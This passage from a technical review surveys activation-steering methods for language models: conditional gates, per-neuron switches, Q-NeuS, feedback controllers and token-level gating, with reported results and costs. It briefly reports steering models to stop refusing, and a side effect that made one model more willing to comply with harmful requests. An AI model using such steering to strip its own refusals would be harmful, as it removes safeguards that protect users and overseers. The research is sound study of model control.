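A switch limits side effects to the texts where it turns on, but doesn't reduce them there. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured both target and side effects on 18 datasets in three models. When they steered models to stop refusing, adding CAST's switch reduced side effects without making the steering less effective. The switch worked less well for reducing bias. It turned on too often because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it. In Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against answers that contradict the supplied context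 also made the model more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

CAST applies the same strength to every prompt that meets its condition. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) instead trains a small gate for each layer and attribute to set the strength based on the activations. The steering directions stay fixed, so the gate can change the steering strength but not which neurons are steered.

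### Switches for individual neurons

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a switch for each neuron, by which they mean a component of a layer's hidden state. With $v$ now pointing away from toxic text, the new activation of neuron $j$ is

$$h_j'=h_j+\alpha\,g(h)\,a_j\,b_j(h_j)\,v_j.$$

Here $g$ is an overall gate like CAST's. The fixed switch $a_j$ is 1 if the neuron reliably distinguishes toxic from harmless text, and 0 otherwise. The dynamic switch $b_j$ is 1 if the neuron's current activation is more likely under toxic text than under harmless text. GAPS would change the neuron in the range-masking example only when its activation is above 3.4, the midpoint between its averages on hateful and harmless text.

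They added these switches to DSAS, a method that uses a probe as the overall gate. The table shows the share of toxic continuations at the best strength that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered a knowledge score by at most 3%.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS + fixed switch | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| DSAS + range rule | 3.80% | 2.60% |
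| DSAS + dynamic switch | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS + both switches | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The dynamic switch beat the fixed one in seven of eight comparisons and the range rule in all eight, across two models, two overall gates and two tasks. So reading a neuron's current activation was usually more useful than knowing that the neuron can encode toxicity. The method was less successful at removing everyday concepts such as "baby" and "church". The version with both switches left 49% to 61% of the original mentions of these concepts.

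*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier as a gate, adjusting neurons only when the classifier predicts from the prompt's activations that the model will fail. The method selects feed-forward neurons whose average activation has opposite signs in correct and incorrect solutions, and pushes their activations towards the values they have in correct solutions.

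Qwen3-1.7B then solved 14 of 23 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 12 of 22 from the 2025 contest, up from 11 and 9. Without the gate it solved 13 and 10, so the evidence for the gate in this test is a difference of three problems. The choice of neurons mattered more, since steering random neurons reduced the scores to 8 and 6.

### How Q-NeuS sets a strength for every neuron

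Pan and colleagues tried fixed settings before building a gate. They had compared 14 subjects from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. For each subject, they multiplied the activations of a layer's 100 most active neurons by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2. When they changed one layer of Qwen2.5-3B at a time, validation accuracy improved for 21 of the 36 layers. The largest gain was 1.17 percentage points.

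Changing all 21 layers together raised test accuracy by 1.36 points, from 31.56% to 32.92%. Changing all 36 lowered it by 2.15 points. The gains from single layers don't add together, either because the changes interact or because some layers passed the validation test by luck.

The effect also varied by subject, with a gain of 5.29 points in chemistry and a loss of 4.95 in philosophy. The philosophy loss was five questions out of 101, so it is only weak evidence that philosophy needs different settings. A more practical problem is that someone has to label each question's subject before the model can use the right neurons.

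Q-NeuS, the system they built next, needs no labels when it runs. At each layer, a small two-layer network reads the feed-forward activations at the last token of the prompt. It outputs a number $g_j$ for each neuron, which sets the neuron's coefficient $c_j$ and new activation $m_j'$:

$$c_j=1+\alpha\,\sigma(g_j),\qquad m_j'=c_j m_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The maximum coefficient is 1.7, so $\alpha=0.7$. For a neuron with $g_j=0$,

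$$c_j=1+0.7\times0.5=1.35,$$

and an activation of 2 becomes 2.7. The coefficient is 1.62 at $g_j=2$ and 1.08 at $g_j=-2$.

All layers share one gate, which also receives 32 learned numbers identifying the current layer. Sharing keeps the gate small, at 40 to 105 million parameters, or 0.32% to 1.46% of the model it controls. Separate gates for each layer would need 34 to 64 times as many parameters. The drawback is that neurons with the same number in different layers, such as neuron 500 in layers 3 and 20, share output weights in the gate even though they are otherwise unrelated.

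To train the gate, Pan and colleagues first list candidate neurons for each subject and layer, namely those with an average activation above 0.1. For each training question they then run four versions of the model, each applying the gate's coefficients to a different random 60% of the candidates. Each version earns a reward of

$$R=\text{correct}+\text{margin}-0.1\times\text{strength}.$$

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Margin" is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one, and "strength" is the average of $(c_j-1)^2$.

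Suppose all coefficients are 1.35. A version that gives the right answer a probability of 50% and the best wrong answer 25% gets a reward of 1 + 0.69 − 0.01 = 1.68. A version that gives them 30% and 40% gets 0 − 0.29 − 0.01 = −0.30. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains the gate by comparing each version's reward with those of the other versions on the same question. The language model's own weights don't change.

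The candidate lists serve only for training. Afterwards, the gate rescales every feed-forward neuron in every layer, including neurons that were never candidates.

### Whether adapting to the query helps

Q-NeuS improved accuracy in all 21 combinations of seven models and three question sets, by between 1.1 and 6.9 points. On MMLU-Pro, Pan and colleagues compared it with the fixed settings and with fine-tuning, in which GRPO trained a small set of added weights instead of a gate. These are the changes for Qwen3-8B, in percentage points:

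| Method | Overall | Health | Business | Chemistry | Mathematics | Subjects improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | +0.45 | +1.21 | −1.26 | −0.44 | +2.58 | 6 of 14 |
| Fine-tuning | +4.13 | +6.67 | +13.84 | +11.45 | −0.74 | 11 of 14 |
| Q-NeuS | +4.33 | +13.94 | +5.03 | +7.49 | −0.74 | 13 of 14 |

Adapting to the query explains only part of Q-NeuS's large lead over fixed settings. Q-NeuS was also trained on thousands of correct answers, while the fixed settings came from average activations and hand-chosen coefficients. Fine-tuning, which also used the correct answers but makes the same change to the model for every question, came within 0.2 points of Q-NeuS, or about five questions in a test of roughly 2,400.

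A better comparison would be with one coefficient per neuron, trained with the same reward and then fixed for every query. If the fixed version did as well, the benefit would come from training, not from adaptation to each query. Pan and colleagues report no such comparison.

The gate responds to the question. In an example with five questions, the researchers compared the 100 neurons that the gate changed most for each. A chemistry question shared 96% of these neurons with its paraphrase, 88% with another chemistry question, 81% with a mathematics question and 45% with an economics question. The settings therefore seem to depend more on the broad kind of question than on its details, though five questions are too few to establish this.

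Results on other tests were mixed when the gate was trained only on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, six of the seven models improved by 2.5 to 5.1 points and one stayed the same. On LiveBench, which includes coding and data analysis, two improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that LiveBench's tasks differ too much from the training questions. A developer would need to test the gate on the kinds of text the model will receive.

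### Amplifying is not ablating

Q-NeuS can't switch a neuron off, because its coefficients never fall below 1. At most, it can reduce a neuron's weight relative to the others by 41%, by leaving that neuron unchanged and multiplying the others by 1.7. Replacing the coefficient with $1+\tanh(g_j)$ would allow values between 0 and 2, so the same kind of gate could weaken hate speech neurons on some texts and leave them unchanged on others.

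CANS can already weaken neurons, but it uses the same factors for every text, and it limits how large or small they can be. Before applying these limits, Wu and colleagues found factors that differed from 1 by as much as 42, but no more than 0.352% of neurons exceeded the limits in any setting they show. Limits on a dynamic gate could likewise prevent extreme changes to a few neurons without restricting most others.

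The reward is a bigger obstacle to using Q-NeuS for concept control, because it measures only whether the model answers correctly, not how concepts such as hate speech, gender or past tense change. A gate that improves answers about health could also change how the model writes about women, and none of the reported tests would detect it. For concept control, the reward would have to favour the intended change and penalise changes in the other concepts. Researchers would then need a full effect matrix on new texts to see whether the gate avoids side effects in general or only on the training texts.

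### Checking the outcome while the model runs

Q-NeuS compares outcomes during training, but afterwards it can't correct a change that doesn't work. A feedback controller can, by measuring the result and adjusting the strength of the change. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten feed-forward neurons in a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Their controller sets the strength at each step based on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

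Without steering, the robot completed 71.4% of its tasks. Fixing the neurons' activations at 20 reduced this to 27.4% when the aim was to raise the arm and to 1.8% when the aim was to move faster. With the feedback controller, success stayed at 71% and 72.5%, respectively. However, the controller barely changed the arm's average speed, which was 14.2 centimetres per second without steering and 14.3 with feedback, against a target of 30.

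*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) argues that ordinary steering methods act like a controller that pushes only in proportion to the current error. Such a controller settles short of its target because it needs some remaining error to keep pushing. The usual remedy is to respond to accumulated error as well, but the robot controller already did this. Its problem is more likely that the ten neurons have little useful influence on speed, since even the strongest fixed setting only reduced the average speed to 12.3 centimetres per second.

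Feedback within an answer also requires the controller to act more than once. CAST checks its condition only on the prompt. Pan and colleagues say that their gate reads the last input token, but they don't say whether it runs again for each generated token. Rerunning the gate makes no difference if the answer is a single letter, but in a long solution to a mathematics problem, coefficients chosen from the question alone could be wrong for later steps.

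## Changing the intervention from token to token

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise an abusive comment thread and then draft a polite reply. A gate that uses only the prompt would probably turn on the hate speech intervention and leave it on during the reply, which doesn't need it. It would also stay off if a harmless prompt led to an answer that turned hateful after 200 tokens. A controller that works token by token can handle both cases, but it has to set when the intervention starts, how strong it is, and when it stops. MAT-Steer's gates set strengths from each token's activations, and other studies have tried simpler rules.

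### Measuring how much steering would change

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered the language, safety and formality of Mistral 7B's answers by adding vectors to the outputs of its attention heads. They first tried fixed schedules. Steering only the first token usually failed to change the language. In one example, the model began its answer to an English question with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at a high strength kept the answer in Italian but made it nonsense. Reducing the strength steadily over the answer worked better, though the best starting strength differed between properties.

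Their method, Dynamic Activation Composition, sets the strength at each step $i$ from the effect that steering would have:

$$\alpha_i=\min\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_i^{\Delta}),\,2\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's prediction for the next token without steering, and $p_i^{\Delta}$ is the prediction with steering at strength 2, both restricted to the most likely tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart the two predictions are. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Two" 90% and "Due" 10%, and steering reverses these. The divergence is 1.76, and the method uses that as the steering strength. A few words later, the text is in Italian, and steering changes a 90/10 split between two Italian words to 95/5. The strength drops to 0.02, which is almost no steering.

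Scalena and colleagues then combined a change of language with either unsafe or informal answers, giving each property its own strength. In most cases this gave the best balance between the two properties and fluency. The strengths usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

The divergence measures how much steering changes the prediction, but not whether the change is an improvement. A vector that breaks the model would also change its predictions a lot, so it would get a high strength. The method also calculates each strength with only one vector on, so it would miss any interaction between vectors. It also takes a lot of computation. With two properties, a direct implementation makes four predictions for every token: one unsteered, one for each property, and one with both at their chosen strengths.

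### Random tokens as a baseline

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether the choice of tokens matters at all. They combined ten SAE features into one steering direction and added it at a single middle layer, using a random draw for each token to determine whether to steer it. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect. The results for Gemma-2-2B were less even:

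| Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Rise in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering about half the tokens, chosen at random, gave 90% of the largest toxicity reduction in the table, but only 43% of the largest rise in fear. Avoiding a few words may be enough to make a text less toxic, whereas a fearful text has to keep expressing fear. In the toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered, so steering fewer tokens kept the text more fluent.

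A gate that reads the model's activations, whether learned or designed by hand, therefore has to beat a random gate that steers the same number of tokens at the same strength. It should also beat weaker steering of every token. If damage grows with the square of steering strength, as Deng's perplexity figures roughly suggested, steering every token at half strength does half as much damage as steering half of them at full strength, for the same total steering. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rises as fewer tokens are steered, but they did not compare the damage from the two approaches when both have the same effect.

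### Choosing which tokens to steer

In *Right Token, Right Time*, the same team (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether informed gates could beat the random one. They kept the direction, layer and strength the same and varied only which tokens each gate steered. As before, they reduced toxicity or induced fear or sadness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used separate texts to tune each gate to steer a set share of tokens, called its budget.

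Both gates use a token's alignment, which is the dot product of the residual stream with the direction of the desired behaviour. The first, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers each token whose alignment is below a threshold, without using the alignments of earlier tokens.

The second, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), is a feedback controller. It compares each token's alignment with a target, much as cruise control compares a car's speed with the set speed. If $s_t$ is the alignment of token $t$ in standard deviations from its usual value, CLABS calculates

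$$e_t=0.75-s_t,\qquad \bar e_t=0.8\,\bar e_{t-1}+0.2\,e_t,\qquad p_t=p_0+e_t+0.2\,\bar e_t.$$

The error $e_t$ is the distance from the target, and $\bar e_t$ is a running average of the error that mostly reflects the last five tokens. CLABS steers the token with probability $p_t$, limited to between 0 and 1. The constant $p_0$ sets the budget.

Suppose $p_0$ is −0.5 and the current token's error is 1. If earlier tokens were on target, the running average is 0.2 and the probability of steering is 54%. If the error has been 1 for a long time, the average is also 1 and the probability is 70%. Once a token reaches the target, the probability falls to zero. The probability therefore depends partly on earlier errors, but much more on the current one.

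At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS had two to three times the effect of the random gate and of gates that steer where the model is uncertain about the next token. When it steered about half the tokens, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on fear and sadness. The share of tokens each gate steered was within four percentage points of its budget in these tests, so the advantage doesn't come from steering more often.

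Eshraghi and colleagues also checked whether the models still followed ordinary instructions. The table shows Gemma's results with toxicity steering, including how often GPT-5 mini chose the steered answer over the unsteered one.

| Gate | Perplexity, 20% budget | 50% | 80% | Preferred, 20% budget | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 | 51.0% | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 52.2% |
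| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 | 52.5% | 56.2% | 51.0% |

Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. At the 80% budget, leaving a random fifth of the tokens unsteered hardly reduced the damage, while CLABS avoided most of it. Taken at face value, this means steering does most of its damage on the fifth of tokens where it is least needed.

The gates may also have steered fewer tokens in this test. The team tuned them on text from the toxicity dataset, and a gate that detects toxicity should act less often on ordinary instructions, while the random gate acts equally often everywhere. That would be desirable, but the budgets would no longer be equal. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which was similar for fear. Ordinary instructions contain little fear, so the gates had no obvious reason to act less often, yet perplexity at the 80% budget was 29.8 with CLABS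 and 44.8 with the random gate. GPT-5 mini preferred the CLABS answers in only 41% of the fear comparisons, so better fluency did not prevent a loss of usefulness.

A further test on Gemma separated the parts of CLABS at a 50% budget:

| What the gate uses | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
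| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from reading the current token. Adding memory raises the reduction from 0.21 to 0.24, but the evidence for memory is weaker because each figure has a standard deviation of 0.02 and there were only three random seeds. Results also vary considerably between set-ups. The random gate achieved a reduction of 0.12 here but 0.237 at the same rate in the earlier study, which used different prompts and allowed answers twice as long.

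The team proved that the CLABS loop settles instead of oscillating if its gains stay within certain limits. The proof assumes that steering changes alignment linearly, so it doesn't guarantee stability in a real transformer. The proof also shows that the running average reduces the remaining error without eliminating it, because old errors gradually lose weight in the average.

### Feedback from layer to layer

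A feedback loop can also run through the layers of a model while it processes a single token. The method in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, called PID Steering, treats the average difference between desired and undesired texts at layer $k$ as an error $r(k)$. The vector it adds is

$$u(k)=K_p\,r(k)+K_i\sum_{j<k}r(j)+K_d\,\big(r(k)-r(k-1)\big).$$

The method uses the same three terms as the robot-arm controller, but accumulates errors over layers instead of time steps. In Gemma-2-2B, it reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for a version using only the first term. Both results had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so the extra terms may have contributed little.

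PID Steering calculates its vectors in advance from training texts. While the model writes, it gets the same push whether or not it is already on target. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, point out that this is effectively control without feedback. Their own method, Activation-LQR, measures the actual state $z_k$ at every layer and adds

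$$u_k=(\beta_k^*-v_k\cdot z_k)\,K_kv_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the concept's direction and $\beta_k^*$ the target level. If the target is 6 and the reading is 4, the strength is 2. At a reading of 6 it is zero, and above 6 the push reverses. The matrix $K_k$ uses a linear approximation of each layer to predict how a push will spread through later layers, and balances reaching the target against keeping the push small. The model repeats these measurements for every new token.

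Skifstad and colleagues report better control of toxicity, truthfulness and refusal than with earlier steering methods. However, the formula steers every text toward the same level, so it can change texts that need no intervention. It handles one concept, and they acknowledge that other concepts can affect the reading when their directions are not orthogonal to that concept's.

Running several such controllers together could make them unstable. For example, if two concepts have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8, and both readings are 1 below target, each controller adds a push of 1 along its own vector. Either push alone would bring its reading to the target, but together they raise each reading by 1.8, overshooting by 0.8. If the next layer receives the state unchanged, the controllers correct again and the readings end up 0.64 below target, so the errors shrink slowly. With three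 such concepts, the first overshoot is 1.6 and the next error is 2.56, so the errors grow. Halving each push or designing the three controllers together would prevent this.

The robot-arm study by Babu and colleagues also included a controller trained by reinforcement learning. At each step it reads the activations of the ten chosen neurons, their latest changes and its own previous settings, then sets a separate strength for each neuron. Its reward depends on both the target behaviour and task completion. When the target was speed, the robot completed 76.1% of its tasks, up from 71.4% without steering, but its average speed stayed at 14.2 centimetres per second. The controller apparently learned to help with the tasks without making the arm faster. The controller also needed separate training for each task.

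### False alarms in a long answer

A detector that is wrong on 2% of tokens will raise about 10 false alarms in a harmless 500-token answer. Ten such detectors, one for each concept, will raise about 100. If their errors are independent, these alarms will affect about 91 different tokens, or 18% of the answer. In the instruction-following test on Gemma, steering a random 20% of tokens raised perplexity from 23.0 to 25.6, so this many false alarms could noticeably affect the text. For all ten detectors together to average one false alarm per answer, each could be wrong on only 0.02% of tokens.

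The problem is worse for rare concepts. Suppose one token in 1,000 is hateful, and the detector flags 98% of hateful tokens and 2% of harmless ones. In 100,000 tokens, it will flag 98 hateful tokens and 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of the tokens it flags will be hateful.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the expected number of false alarms per detector from 10 to 0.2 if errors on neighbouring tokens were independent. These errors are probably correlated, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. A word like "kill" in a sentence about weeds could mislead the detector for several tokens. Waiting for a second alarm would also let the first hateful token through.

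### What remains after steering stops

An intervention on one token can affect later tokens even after it is turned off. For every token, each attention block computes a key, which later tokens use to find relevant information, and a value, which contains the information they copy. The model caches both so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. If a controller steers token 50 at layer 16, the token's keys and values in all later layers come from the altered residual stream. The model can still use them when it processes token 51, even if the controller has switched off. An intervention after the last attention block would not change the cached keys and values.

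Steered text also has a lasting influence because the model continues from the words it has already written. In a variant of random steering, Eshraghi and colleagues randomly chose which answers to steer and steered only the first tokens of those answers. At budgets from 10% to 90%, steering the first 32 tokens of Gemma's answers reduced toxicity by about 0.20 to 0.26 per steered answer, close to the reduction of 0.263 from steering 87% of all tokens. Steering the first 64 tokens did no better. Fear rose by only about 0.08 to 0.12 with 32 tokens and 0.10 to 0.18 with 64, compared with 0.251 from steering 87% of all tokens. The effect of early steering evidently lasted longer for toxicity than for fear.

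These results don't separate the influence of the cache from that of the text. One could test this by stopping steering after 32 tokens, keeping the text, and recomputing its keys and values without steering before the model continues. Any remaining effect would come from the text alone. The same recomputation could remove a false alarm's effect from the cache, but the model would have to reprocess every token from the false alarm onward.

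### The running cost

Reading a concept from the activations takes very little computation. CFP needs one dot product per token, which Eshraghi and colleagues estimate at about a millionth of the computation needed to run the model. Reading ten concepts at all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model would add only about 0.01%. Running the larger Q-NeuS gate at every layer for every token, by contrast, would increase computation by at least a tenth, and by half or more where the gate is largest relative to the model.

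Large models also have to be split across several GPUs, which makes it harder to read and change activations during a run. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system for this, tested on models with up to 70 billion parameters. On four GPUs, Llama-3.1-70B produced about 20 tokens per second while the system recorded activations at every layer. Recording 1,500 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes for each type of activation, but a gate that uses only the current token can avoid most of that.

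The system can add steering vectors without running extra passes through the model or discarding the cache. Desai and colleagues say this does not reduce speed, but they give no timings with steering on and off. Their headline figure, a 41-fold speed-up, compares two ways of recording activations, not steering speed. Some of the other figures look unreliable. The caption of one speed table still includes an instruction to replace dummy values, and the steering results list layers 35 and 62 of an 8-billion-parameter model that has only 32 layers. The overhead of steering a large model token by token is therefore still uncertain, although the arithmetic suggests that it should be small for simple gates.

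### Several concepts or individual neurons

| Method | What it adjusts as the model runs | Several concepts at once | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Activation Composition | Strength of each vector | Yes | No |
| MAT-Steer | Strength of each vector | Yes | No |
| Random steering | Whether to steer each token | No | No |
| CFP and CLABS | Whether to steer each token | No | No |
| PID Steering | Nothing | No | No |
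| Activation-LQR | Strength at each layer | No | No |
| Robot-arm controller | Strength of ten neurons | No | Yes |

None of these methods controls several concepts through individual neurons while adjusting the intervention as the model runs. Range masking responds to each neuron's current activation, but Haider and colleagues used it to remove one concept at a time. Among the neuron-level methods, the robot-arm controller comes closest, but Babu and colleagues list multi-concept control as future work, as Kavuri and colleagues do for NEAT.
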